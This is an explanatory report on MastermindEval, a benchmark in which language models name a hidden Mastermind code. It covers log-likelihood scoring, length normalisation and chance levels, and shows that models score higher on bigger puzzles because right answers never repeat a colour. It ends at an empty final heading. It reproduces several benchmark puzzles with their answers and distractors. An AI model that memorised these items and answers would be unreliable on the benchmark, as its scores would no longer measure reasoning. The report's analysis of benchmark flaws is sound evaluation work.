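# Why language models can score higher on harder multiple-choice problems

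## How does a language model answer a multiple-choice problem, and what makes a problem complex?

Researchers often test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on multiple-choice problems. Accuracy normally falls as the problems get bigger, but in a few tests it rises. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025) tested models on *MastermindEval*, a set of puzzles based on the board game Mastermind. The models picked the right answer more often in bigger puzzles, but failed nearly all of those puzzles when they had to write the answer themselves.

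A language model picks an answer using the probabilities it computes for the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given "The capital of France is", the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, ideally a high one for "Paris". It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers have it predict each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before and repeatedly adjust its parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. An evaluator can also use the probabilities directly, without having the model write an answer.

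### A Mastermind puzzle

In Mastermind one player hides a code of c colours, chosen from n possible colours with repeats allowed, and the other player tries to find it by guessing. Every guess earns two numbers. Black hits count the colours that stand in the right position, and white hits count the colours that occur in the code but stand somewhere else in it. For a secret code s and a guess g, Golde and colleagues write the rule as

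$$b=\sum_{i=1}^{c}\delta(s_i,g_i),\qquad w=\max_{\tilde g\in \mathrm{Perm}(g)}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{c}\delta(s_i,\tilde g_i)\Big)-b,$$

where δ is 1 if two colours match and 0 if they do not, and Perm(g) is the set of all reorderings of the guess. To get the white hits, find the reordering that agrees with the code in the most positions, then take away the positions that were right already.

In each MastermindEval puzzle, a program has already made guesses until only one code fits all the feedback. The program uses a strategy that the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in 1977. The model has to name the one remaining code, and the feedback on each earlier guess is a hint.

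One puzzle from the benchmark has two positions and the colours green, purple, pink and brown. The only earlier guess is "green, pink", and the hint is that both colours are in the code but in the wrong position (b = 0, w = 2), so the answer is "pink, green". The options are "pink, pink", "pink, green", "purple, green" and "brown, green". The three wrong options, called distractors, each differ from the answer in only one colour, which makes them close distractors. Another version of the benchmark uses random distractors, which are wrong codes drawn at random.

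### Log-likelihood scoring

A simple program can mark answers to multiple-choice problems, but free text is harder to mark. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are language models.

The usual method is log-likelihood scoring. The evaluator appends the first option to the prompt, reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the option, takes the logarithm of each probability and adds the logarithms up. The evaluator repeats this for every option, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. The model writes no reasoning and no answer. For a prompt x and an option a with the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the score is

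$$S(a)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(a_j\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}).$$

Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, and it spares the computer from handling vanishingly small products.

The puzzle above can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. Suppose that each colour is one token, and ignore the commas.

| Option | First colour | Second colour, given the first | Product | Sum of logarithms |
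|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink, green | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| purple, green | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| pink, pink | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| brown, green | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

"Pink, green" has the highest product, so the model chooses it and gets the point. But the four products add up to only 0.26, and the rest of the probability lies on codes that are not among the options. Suppose green has the remaining 0.40 as a first colour, and pink has 0.70 after green. Then "green, pink" has a probability of 0.28, nearly twice that of the right answer. A model that wrote its own answer by taking the most probable colour each time would write "green, pink", even though it is the earlier guess, which the hint has ruled out. In the multiple-choice version, the model cannot choose it, because Golde and colleagues kept all earlier guesses out of the options. The same probabilities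 can therefore lead to a right choice and a wrong written answer.

Evaluators differ on whether the prompt should list the options. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layouts in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores each answer text as a continuation. In the lettered layout, the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator scores the letters. A hybrid layout lists the answers without letters, and the evaluator scores the full texts. The choice of layout can raise or lower a model's score substantially. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for Mistral-7B with the cloze layout and 72.4% with the lettered one, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B dropped from 38.0% to 26.6%, about the score expected from guessing.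 The text of a MastermindEval puzzle contains the colours and the hints but not the options, as in the cloze layout.

### Correcting for length

Every extra token multiplies the probability of an option by a number below one, so a plain sum works against long options. Take a one-token answer with a probability of 0.20 and a four-token answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.60 each. The totals are −1.61 and −2.04, and the short answer wins. Divide each total by the number of tokens and the scores become −1.61 and −0.51, and now the long answer wins. This division is length normalisation:

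$$S_{\text{norm}}(a)=\frac{S(a)}{m}.$$

Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* because their mathematics questions offer answers such as "(0,0)" alongside answers such as "no stationary points".

Normalising by the number of tokens has a drawback, though. Two models can give every string the same probability and still get different normalised scores because they split text into different tokens. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* raises this objection and argues for dividing by the number of bytes instead. It also describes subtracting the model's prior preference, which is how probable the model finds the option without the prompt. EleutherAI is the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that many researchers use to run such tests. According to the program's *Scoring & Metrics* documentation, it reports both plain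 and length-normalised accuracy for multiple-choice tasks by default. Its current code normalises by the number of characters.

Normalising probably doesn't always help. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it often over-corrects and favours longer answers, and proposes a score with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar problem in grammar tests that compare pairs of sentences. "Himself" takes two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns take one, so the comparison depends partly on how the words are split into tokens.

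Length bias is mild in Mastermind because all four options have the same number of colours. A longer code lowers all four totals together, and only the spelling of the colour names can make one option longer than another. Although Golde and colleagues used the plain sum, length bias is unlikely to have caused the rise they found.

### Who scores this way in 2026

Log-likelihood scoring remains routine for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. EleutherAI released a new version of the harness, *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), in May 2026, and LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* still defines a multiple-choice task as computing a log-probability for each answer. Raimondi and colleagues recently used the harness to test five open-weight models on CompMath-MCQ, a set of 1,500 new graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each. The models' accuracies ranged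 from 70.4% to 89.4%.

They could not do the same with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the interfaces they used for these closed models did not provide token probabilities. Instead they listed the three options in the prompt, told the model to reply with a number in a fixed format, and counted any other reply as wrong. The closed models scored between 86.5% and 90.9%. Because the two groups of models were tested differently, the small gap between the best model in each group is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

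Biderman and colleagues note that many companies' interfaces hide log-probabilities, which forces evaluators to use generated text and adds noise from how the prompt is worded and how the answer is extracted. Some companies reveal the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that OpenAI does so. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) considers these probabilities enough to rank options. They are enough as long as every token of every option is among those few, which is likely for the letters A to D but less likely for a code that contains an improbable colour.

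When a model's probabilities are available, using them to score the options takes little computation. Scoring takes one run of the model per option, while writing an answer takes one run per token. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned writing tasks into tasks of scoring fixed answers, and evaluation took less than a thirty-fifth of the time on average. This speed gives developers good reason to score options when they check a model repeatedly during training.

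### Chance level

A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% right. This is the chance level, and it depends on the number of options: in CompMath-MCQ it is one third. To compare tests with different chance levels, evaluators rescale the accuracy. Qian and colleagues use, among other methods,

$$r=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{y-b}{1-b}\Big)$$

for an accuracy y and a chance level b (here unrelated to black hits), so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The lowest result on CompMath-MCQ, 70.4%, becomes 0.56. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a test of whether models can identify the numerical precision at which they run, corrects for chance in this spirit, and also gives all options the same number of tokens so that length cannot affect the plain sum.

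The answer format makes a large difference for Mastermind. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, however big the puzzle is. In the free-answer version, where the model must write the code, a random code is right 1 time in 16 in the smallest puzzles and 1 time in 1,296 in the largest that Golde and colleagues used for multiple choice. Chance alone therefore explains part of the difference in scores between the two formats.

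### Four things called complexity

When people call one Mastermind puzzle more complex than another, they may have any of four properties in mind.

The simplest measure is the number of possible codes, n^c. The multiple-choice puzzles come in three sizes, written as (c, n). The sizes are (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 6), which have 16, 125 and 1,296 possible codes. Golde and colleagues varied size when they reported the effect of "game complexity", so it is clearest to use "complexity" only for size.

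Bigger puzzles tend to need more hints, but the number can differ by a factor of two between puzzles of the same size. Puzzles of size (2, 4) have one to three hints in the dataset *mastermind 24 prompt*. Puzzles of size (5, 7) have three to six in *mastermind 57 prompt*, which is for the free-answer version. In one of these larger puzzles, five hints reduce the 16,807 possible codes to 3,125, then 488, 36, 3 and finally 1. In another, three hints reduce them to 1,275, then 59 and finally 1.

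A problem's complexity also depends on how many steps of deduction it takes. The "green, pink" puzzle takes hardly any. Another puzzle of the same size uses the colours yellow, blue, black and brown, and gives two hints. The guess "yellow, brown" has one correct colour in the wrong position, and the guess "blue, yellow" has one colour in the correct position. The first hint allows two cases, one where yellow is second and one where brown is first and there is no yellow. The second case contradicts the second hint, because neither blue nor yellow could be in its guessed position. Yellow must therefore be second, and the hints rule out yellow, brown and blue for the first position, so the answer is "black, yellow". In a four-colour puzzle from *mastermind 46 random*, a single hint gives one colour in the correct position and two in the wrong position, out of "blue, brown, black, white". Any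 of the four colours could be the well-placed one, and any of the remaining three could be the absent one, so the solver faces twelve cases before reading the next hint. There is no official count of steps because the number depends on the method, and a solver who checks every code against every hint doesn't need to consider cases.

The last property is how hard the right option is to tell from the others, which depends more on the options than on the puzzle. Hangya and colleagues illustrate it with the question of which European country first abolished capital punishment, for which their answer key gives Norway. Picking Norway over "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6" requires only recognizing that the answer must be a country, while picking it over Germany, Italy and Poland requires some knowledge of the subject. In the harness's description of *MastermindEval*, "easy" and "hard" refer to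 random and close distractors, respectively, at every puzzle size.

The right option can become easier to pick out even as a puzzle gains more codes, more hints and a longer deduction. For example, random distractors look less like the answer as the puzzles grow, because a random wrong code has about a 1 in n chance of matching the right one in any given position.

| Size (c, n) | Possible codes | Chance level with four options | Chance level for a free answer | Positions in which a random wrong code differs from the right one, on average |
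|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 16 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6 of 2 |
| (3, 5) | 125 | 25% | 0.8% | 2.4 of 3 |
| (4, 6) | 1,296 | 25% | 0.08% | 3.3 of 4 |

Close distractors differ in one position at every size, so this particular change does not affect them. With random distractors, it is a possible confound, which is something that varies with complexity and also affects the score, so that an observer mistakes its effect for that of the ability being tested. If accuracy rises from (2, 4) to (4, 6), the model may be handling big puzzles better, or the wrong answers may have become easier to reject.

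## What happened when the Mastermind puzzles got bigger?

Golde and colleagues tested language models on playing a whole game of Mastermind, writing down the only code that fits a finished set of hints, and choosing that code from four options. As the puzzles grew, almost every model got much worse at playing and at writing the code, but every model given the four options got better at choosing the right one. The scores date from March 2025, and the models from 2024 and early 2025.

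### How a program prepared the puzzles

The program that prepares the puzzles follows a strategy that Knuth (1976), in *The Computer as Master Mind*, worked out for winning in few guesses. Before each guess, the program lists the codes that are still possible. For every guess it could make, it groups these codes by the feedback they would produce and finds the largest group. The best guess is the one whose largest group is smallest, because no more codes than that can remain after the feedback. If S is the set of possible codes and f(g, s) is the feedback on guess g when the hidden code is s, the rule is

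$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \max_{r}\ \big|\{s\in S: f(g,s)=r\}\big|,$$

where r runs through the possible pairs of black and white hits.

At the smallest size, with colours numbered 1 to 4, there are 16 codes. The program opens with 12, which leaves at most six codes after the feedback. Opening with 11 could leave nine, because nine codes contain no 1. Suppose 12 gets no hits, which leaves 33, 34, 43 and 44. Several guesses would leave at most two codes. Knuth breaks such ties in favour of a guess that could be the answer, and then takes the lowest number, here 33. If 33 gets one black hit, 34 and 43 remain. The program tries 34, gets two white hits, and has only 43 left. The three guesses and their feedback form a puzzle whose answer is 43.

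Knuth proved that this strategy always wins the standard game, with four positions and six colours, in five guesses or fewer. The article also sets the reader a puzzle much like those in MastermindEval:

| Guess | Feedback | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | one black hit | 256 |
| 1344 | one white hit | 44 |
| 3526 | one black hit, two white hits | 7 |
| 1462 | one black hit, one white hit | 1 |

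The answer is 3632. The guess 1462 contradicts the earlier feedback, so it could not be right. Knuth still calls it "a brilliant stroke" because its feedback distinguishes all seven remaining codes, and guessing any of those seven would not have guaranteed a win in five guesses. The strategy picks each guess for the information it adds to the earlier ones, so a solver usually has to combine several hints.

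The published puzzles don't follow Knuth's strategy exactly, however. His strategy opens with two colours, as in 1122, but in 25 puzzles from *mastermind 46 random*, every opening guess has four different colours, as in 1234. That opening can leave as many as 312 possible codes instead of 256, and Knuth thought a player who used it could not be sure of winning in five guesses. The puzzles are still valid because a puzzle only needs guesses that leave a single possible code, but the models were given different hints from those Knuth's opening would have produced.

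Golde and colleagues share the puzzles through the flair account on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site. The account lists about 30,400 puzzles of size (2, 4), 37,100 of size (3, 5) and 36,100 of size (4, 6). The (2, 4) puzzles are repetitive. If colour names don't matter, there are fewer than 3,000 ways to combine a two-colour code with one, two or three guesses, so the same deduction must come up at least ten times on average, with different colours.

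### Playing the game

A model that plays the game itself has 12 guesses and gets feedback after each one. It is prompted to analyse all the earlier feedback step by step before each new guess. Each model played 100 games at each size, and Golde and colleagues replayed any game that a model won on its first guess. The table shows the share of games that each of four models won. For comparison, it also shows the share that a player would win by ignoring the feedback and never repeating a guess, calculated from the number of possible codes.

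| Size (c, n) | Ignoring the feedback | Qwen-2.5 7B | Phi-4 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, 5) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| (4, 6) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| (5, 7) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Qwen-2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, won no more of the smallest games than a player who ignored the feedback would have. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly did better, but they also lost most of the games at (4, 6). Only o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, won most of them. Its responses got much longer as the games grew, while Phi-4's got only somewhat longer. Still, o3-mini won only 60% of games at (6, 8) and 29% at (7, 9).

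A model can lose because it guesses badly or because it fails to see what the feedback implies. To examine the second cause, Golde and colleagues counted "perfect games", in which the model's guesses narrow the possibilities to one code and the model names that code on its next guess. GPT-4o did this in 67% of games at (2, 4), 17% at (3, 5) and 9% at (4, 6). The figures for o3-mini were 96%, 86% and 78%. So most of the models often failed to name the code when their own guesses had left only one possibility.

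### Writing the code and choosing it

The written test isolates this last step. The model gets all the hints from a game the program has played and has one attempt to write the secret code. Golde and colleagues otherwise used the same setup as for the full game, with 100 puzzles per size, so the models could presumably still reason in writing before they answered. The multiple-choice test used all the puzzles and was scored by log-likelihood, so the models wrote nothing.

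The multiple-choice test has one version with random distractors and one with close distractors. One puzzle from *mastermind 46 random* has the answer "red, blue, black, brown" and the random distractor "green, brown, green, white", which differs from the answer in every position. A close distractor could be "red, blue, green, brown", which differs in only one. The two versions overlap in small puzzles. At (2, 4), 6 of the 15 wrong codes differ from the right one in a single position, so a random distractor has about a 40% chance of also being close. At (4, 6), the chance is below 2%.

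Eight open models took both the written and the multiple-choice test. Each table cell gives the accuracy at (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 6), in that order. The models marked R1 are versions of Qwen-2.5 that the company DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger model R1.

| Model | Writing the code | Choosing, random distractors | Choosing, close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.09, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.43, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.42, 0.53 |
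| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.25, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.31, 0.48, 0.70 | 0.37, 0.48, 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.40, 0.56 | 0.26, 0.42, 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.13, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.42, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.56 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 0.14, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.38, 0.52, 0.72 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.61 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.50, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5 (R1) 1.5B | 0.07, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.58 |
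| Qwen-2.5 (R1) 7B | 0.49, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.39, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.38, 0.41 |
| **Mean of these eight (computed here)** | **0.22, 0.04, 0.01** | **0.31, 0.45, 0.62** | **0.34, 0.45, 0.55** |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34, 0.09, 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.62, 0.14, 0.03 | not tested | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.99, 1.00, 0.99 | not tested | not tested |

In the multiple-choice test, every model scored higher each time the puzzles got bigger, with both random and close distractors. In the written test, every model except o3-mini fell to 3% or less at (4, 6). The contrast was sharpest for the smallest model, Qwen-2.5 (R1) 1.5B, which wrote no correct codes at (3, 5) or (4, 6) but chose the correct one 45% and 65% of the time with random distractors.

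With 100 puzzles per size, the written scores can be off by up to ten percentage points, so the difference between 1% and 3% could easily be chance. Phi-4's drop from 50% to 3% is far too large to be chance. In early 2025, o3-mini solved practically all of the bigger puzzles, so they are not beyond language models.

A model could be good at writing the code but bad at choosing it. Qwen-2.5 (R1) 7B wrote the right code in 49% of the smallest puzzles, almost as often as Phi-4, but scored close to chance when it had to choose. At (4, 6) it was the worst of the eight models at choosing, and the 1.5B version beat it at every puzzle size, possibly because DeepSeek had trained the 7B model to work problems out in writing, which log-likelihood scoring doesn't allow. However, the 1.5B version had the same kind of training and did well without writing.

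### How large is the rise?

With random distractors, six of the eight models scored between 22% and 31% at (2, 4), where guessing gives 25%. Saying that these models handle hard puzzles better than easy ones could mislead, because they did about as well as guessing on the easy ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the mean rises from 0.07 to 0.50 with random distractors and from 0.12 to 0.40 with close distractors.

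Qwen-2.5 3B scored 22% and Llama-3.2 3B scored 23% with random distractors at (2, 4), both worse than guessing. With about 30,000 puzzles, bad luck is unlikely to explain this, even allowing for the repeated deductions. These models were probably slightly biased toward wrong codes in the smallest puzzles. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from that bias disappearing in bigger puzzles.

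Golde and colleagues write that models do consistently better with random distractors than with close ones, which makes sense if similar codes are harder to tell apart. Their scores support this only at (4, 6), where all eight models did better with random distractors, by an average of seven percentage points. At (3, 5) the mean scores were equal. At (2, 4) seven models did worse with random distractors and one did equally well. Overlap between the two kinds of distractor could make the difference at (2, 4) small, but it wouldn't make random distractors harder. The make-up of the right and wrong codes is a more likely cause of the lower scores.

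The mean score rises by 21 points with close distractors, which stay equally similar to the answer at every size, and by 32 points with random ones. Random distractors may become easier to reject as the puzzles grow because they look less and less like the answer. This may account for some of the extra 11 points, but it can't explain the rise with close distractors.

### The explanation that Golde and colleagues offer

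Golde and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may seem counterintuitive. They suggest that "in highly constrained settings" a model can use statistical regularities from pretraining to eliminate wrong options, and that the structure of the problem may let it draw on implicit knowledge without explicit step-by-step deduction. On this view, a model given a set of hints assigns wrong codes a lower probability than the right one without working out why they are wrong.

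They point out that ranking four given codes is simpler than searching for a code, and that a good score does not necessarily carry over to playing the game. One limitation they give for the benchmark is that they cannot determine whether the models reason or match patterns from pretraining. They also don't know whether the pretraining data contained games of Mastermind. They conclude that models are good at eliminating unlikely answers, probably because of how pretraining works, but that this does not amount to robust logical reasoning.

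The explanation plausibly accounts for models scoring above chance, but it accounts less fully for the rise. If regularities from pretraining helped equally at every size, accuracy would be above 25% and flat. They have to help more in bigger puzzles, and Golde and colleagues don't explain why they would. The words "highly constrained" may point to a reason, since bigger puzzles usually come with more hints and each hint rules out more codes. But in the written test, scores were lower on puzzles with more hints. The stronger models often succeeded when a single hint was enough to determine the code, and almost never when they needed four. If extra hints cause the rise, we still need to know why hints that a model can't combine when it writes the code help it rank four options.

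The explanation could also be read in a way that has little to do with the hints. Pretraining might make some codes more probable than others, and the right code might happen to be among the probable ones more often as the puzzles grow. That would still be a statistical regularity, but Golde and colleagues' phrase "well-informed eliminations" would overstate what the model was doing.

### What they did not test

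Golde and colleagues did not run an experiment to decide between these readings. They also did not include a hint-free control, in which the prompt shows the model the colours but no feedback, and the options' probabilities come from that prompt. If accuracy also rose with size in that control, the hints could not be the cause.

The puzzle sizes also don't separate code length from the number of colours, because every size has two more colours than positions. A set of (2, 6) puzzles would show the effect of changing only the number of colours, and a set of (4, 4) puzzles would do the same for length. The number of hints tends to grow with size as well. Golde and colleagues broke down the written scores by the number of hints, but not the multiple-choice scores. The same breakdown of the multiple-choice scores would have shown whether models choose better with four hints than with two at the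 same size.

They also limited the multiple-choice test to open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, citing a lack of computing power for larger open models. GPT-4o and o3-mini took only the other tests. It is therefore unclear whether larger models' scores would also rise, or would already be so high on the small puzzles that they had little room to improve. Among the eight models tested, larger ones did not always score higher. With random distractors, Phi-3.5-mini did better than Phi-4 at (3, 5) and (4, 6), although Phi-4 has nearly four times as many parameters.

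### Larger puzzles and later work

No one appears to have published newer scores on the multiple-choice puzzles by December 2026. Researchers still use Mastermind, but mainly as a game for models to play. *LatentGym* (2026), for example, has a model play ten games in a row, with ten guesses each, and the hidden codes share a pattern that the model can learn. In one version, the four digits of every code are in ascending order. Once a model has learned this, it has to consider only 15 codes instead of 1,296. Scores from such games can't be compared with scores for choosing among four options, but the example shows how much a pattern in the answers can narrow the possibilities before a solver gets any feedback.

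Golde and colleagues have since added larger puzzles that could extend the trend. flair now lists about 1,230 multiple-choice puzzles of size (5, 7) and 1,270 of size (6, 8), each in a version with random distractors and one with close distractors, as well as more than 3,000 puzzles of each size for written answers. A (6, 8) puzzle has 262,144 possible codes, and the puzzles in *mastermind 68 prompt* have four to seven hints. In one of them, six hints reduce the possible codes to 46,656, then 6,757, 706, 16, 3 and 1. Exactly 46,656 (6⁶) codes contain neither of two given colours, so this game seems to have opened with a two-colour guess, as Knuth recommended.

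The opening therefore seems to differ between the (4, 6) and the (6, 8) puzzles, and anyone plotting both scores on one curve would have to allow for that. The larger sets have enough puzzles to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points, which would be ample for detecting a rise like the one between (3, 5) and (4, 6). But Golde and colleagues' description for the LM Evaluation Harness lists only the three original sizes, so the standard version of the benchmark will not give scores for the larger ones.

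## Could a rule that ignores the hints produce the same rising scores?

It could. In 295 published multiple-choice puzzles, no correct code repeats a colour, although the game allows repeats and many of the wrong options have them. A solver could therefore ignore the hints and pick at random among the options that don't repeat a colour. This rule would score about as well as the eight models did on average, at every size and with both kinds of distractor. The rule and its predicted scores are this report's own calculation from the published puzzles and scores, not a finding of Golde and colleagues.

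### No right code repeats a colour

When a model plays a whole game, the program that Golde and colleagues wrote draws the secret code at random from all n^c combinations. If the multiple-choice puzzles had come about in the same way, a quarter of the right codes at (2, 4) would contain a repeat, as would about half at (3, 5) and nearly three quarters at (4, 6). The actual codes look quite different:

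| Puzzles counted | Right codes without a repeat | Number expected from random codes | Distractors without a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), close distractors | 100 of 100 | 75 | 189 of 300 (63%) |
| (3, 5), random distractors | 95 of 95 | 46 | 123 of 285 (43%) |
| (4, 6), random distractors | 100 of 100 | 28 | 89 of 300 (30%) |

Luck can't explain this. Repeats are rarest in two-colour codes, and even then the chance that none of 100 randomly drawn codes would contain one is about 1 in 3 trillion.

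The 295 puzzles are only about 0.3% of the three sets, but they seem to be a fair sample. In the (3, 5) set, for example, their serial numbers run from 270 to 36,723, in no particular order. The rest may include a few right codes with repeats, but if these made up more than 3% of a set, a sample of 100 would probably have included one. The count covers three of the six combinations of size and distractor type. The other three presumably have the same kind of right code, since Golde and colleagues derived both multiple-choice versions from their pre-played games.

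Two of the puzzles show how much the pattern can give away:

| | Size (2, 4), close distractors | Size (4, 6), random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Possible colours | brown, pink, black, orange | black, white, yellow, red, brown, green |
| Hints | "black, brown": one white hit; "brown, pink": no hits | "white, brown, yellow, red": one black hit, two white hits; "black, white, yellow, yellow": two black hits, one white hit; "yellow, white, yellow, brown": two black hits, one white hit |
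| Right code | orange, black | brown, white, yellow, black |
| Distractors | "orange, orange"; "orange, brown"; "brown, black" | "white, white, red, white"; "brown, yellow, yellow, yellow"; "black, green, brown, black" |
| Chance that the hint-blind rule is right | 1 in 3 | certain |

The small puzzle is easy to solve from its hints. The second hint excludes brown and pink, so the first hint must be about black, which belongs in second place, and only orange can go before it. The hint-blind rule does badly here because it rejects only "orange, orange". The large puzzle is much harder to solve from its hints, but the rule gets it right immediately because all three distractors repeat a colour.

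Puzzles in which the right code is the only repeat-free option become more common as the codes get longer. There were none among the 100 puzzles counted at (2, 4), 11 among the 95 at (3, 5) and 42 among the 100 at (4, 6).

flair has also published versions of the puzzles with different wording, and the examples available from them fit the pattern. In one from *mastermind 46*, the right code is "red, white, pink, green" and every distractor repeats a colour. In one from *mastermind 35*, the right code is "brown, white, green", but the distractors are repeat-free as well, so the rule could only guess. The prompt in that set explains how to count a colour that appears several times, which tells the model that repeats are possible.

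The codes may have no repeats because the program picks their colours one by one without putting each back. All 295 opening guesses are also free of repeats, which fits this explanation. Later guesses do contain repeats, such as "black, white, yellow, yellow" above, so the part of the program that chooses them evidently treats repeats as possible.

### What the rule scores

Suppose that k of the three distractors are repeat-free. The rule then picks among k + 1 options, and it is right with probability 1/(k + 1). If each distractor is repeat-free with probability p, independently of the others, the rule's average accuracy is

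$$A(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{3}{k}p^k(1-p)^{3-k}\,\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^4}{4p}.$$

The short form on the right follows from the identity $\binom{3}{k}/(k+1) = \binom{4}{k+1}/4$, which turns the sum into the chance of at least one success in four tries, divided by 4p. When every distractor is repeat-free (p = 1), the rule scores 25%, the same as guessing. As p approaches 0, its score approaches 100%.

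For random distractors, p is the share of all codes that have no repeated colour. The first colour of such a code can be any of the n colours, the second any of the n − 1 others, and so on. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 of the 16 codes at (2, 4), 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 of the 125 at (3, 5), and 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 of the 1,296 at (4, 6). The values of p are 0.75, 0.48 and 0.28, and the formula gives accuracies of 0.33, 0.48 and 0.66.

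A program makes a close distractor by replacing one of the c colours in the right code with one of the n − 1 others, so there are c(n − 1) possible close distractors. A close distractor is repeat-free only if the new colour is one of the n − c that the right code doesn't use, so c(n − c) of them are repeat-free. At the three sizes, that is 4 of 6, 6 of 12 and 8 of 20.

These numbers are small enough that drawing one distractor noticeably changes the odds for the next, so the independent formula is not quite right. At (2, 4), there are 20 ways to choose three distractors from the six close codes. All three are repeat-free in 4 of these ways, two are in 12, and one is in 4. The rule's accuracy is therefore

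$$\frac{4\times\frac14+12\times\frac13+4\times\frac12}{20}=\frac{7}{20}=0.35.$$

The same calculation gives 0.45 at (3, 5) and 0.54 at (4, 6).

Neither calculation accounts for Golde and colleagues excluding earlier guesses from the options. This matters most at (2, 4), where only 15 codes are wrong. If the three random distractors are all different, the rule scores 0.34 there when the puzzle has one earlier guess with no repeated colour, 0.35 with two such guesses, and about 0.33 when a third guess that repeats a colour is added. At (4, 6), removing three or four codes from more than a thousand makes no visible difference.

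The calculation can be checked without any of these assumptions by applying the rule to each published puzzle and averaging its chances of success. The averages are 0.36 for the (2, 4) puzzles with close distractors, 0.49 for the (3, 5) puzzles with random ones, and 0.66 for the (4, 6) puzzles with random ones, compared with calculated values of 0.35, 0.48 and 0.66.

### How close the rule comes to the models

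The table sets the rule's calculated accuracy beside the mean accuracy of the eight models that Golde and colleagues tested.

| Size (c, n) | Random distractors: rule | Random distractors: models | Close distractors: rule | Close distractors: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| (3, 5) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (4, 6) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The rule's scores stay within about 4 percentage points of the models' scores. From the smallest puzzles to the largest, both gain 32 points with random distractors. With close distractors, the rule gains 19 points and the models gain 21. Because the rule ignores the hints, its gains come entirely from the options.

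The rule also accounts for the models doing better with random distractors than with close ones at (4, 6) but slightly worse at (2, 4). With random distractors, the rule scores 2 points worse at (2, 4), 3 points better at (3, 5) and 12 points better at (4, 6). At (2, 4), 75% of random codes have no repeats, compared with 67% of close ones, so the rule eliminates close distractors more often. At (4, 6), 28% of random codes and 40% of close ones have no repeats, so it eliminates random distractors more often. The match isn't exact, since the models did only 7 points better with random distractors at (4, 6). But the rule predicts the direction of the difference at both sizes, and similarity to the answer doesn't.

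The same pattern in the codes could help explain why models scored so much higher when choosing an answer than when writing one. At (4, 6), ruling out codes with repeats eliminates, on average, more than two of the three random distractors. In the free-answer version, it still leaves 360 possible codes. A model that wrote one of these at random would be right 1 time in 360, compared with 1 in 1,296 for a guess among all codes, but its score would still round to zero in the published results. A preference for repeat-free codes can therefore add 40 percentage points to a multiple-choice score but almost nothing to a free-answer score.

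A model can behave like the rule without seeing the four options side by side. Log-likelihood scoring evaluates each option separately, and whether a code repeats a colour depends only on that code. The model only needs to give a colour a lower probability once that colour has already appeared. Pretraining could plausibly produce this tendency, since lists in ordinary text rarely repeat an item. The prompt may also encourage it, because *mastermind 35* uses the phrase "secret 3-color code", which a reader could easily take to mean a code with three different colours.

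### Do the models actually use it?

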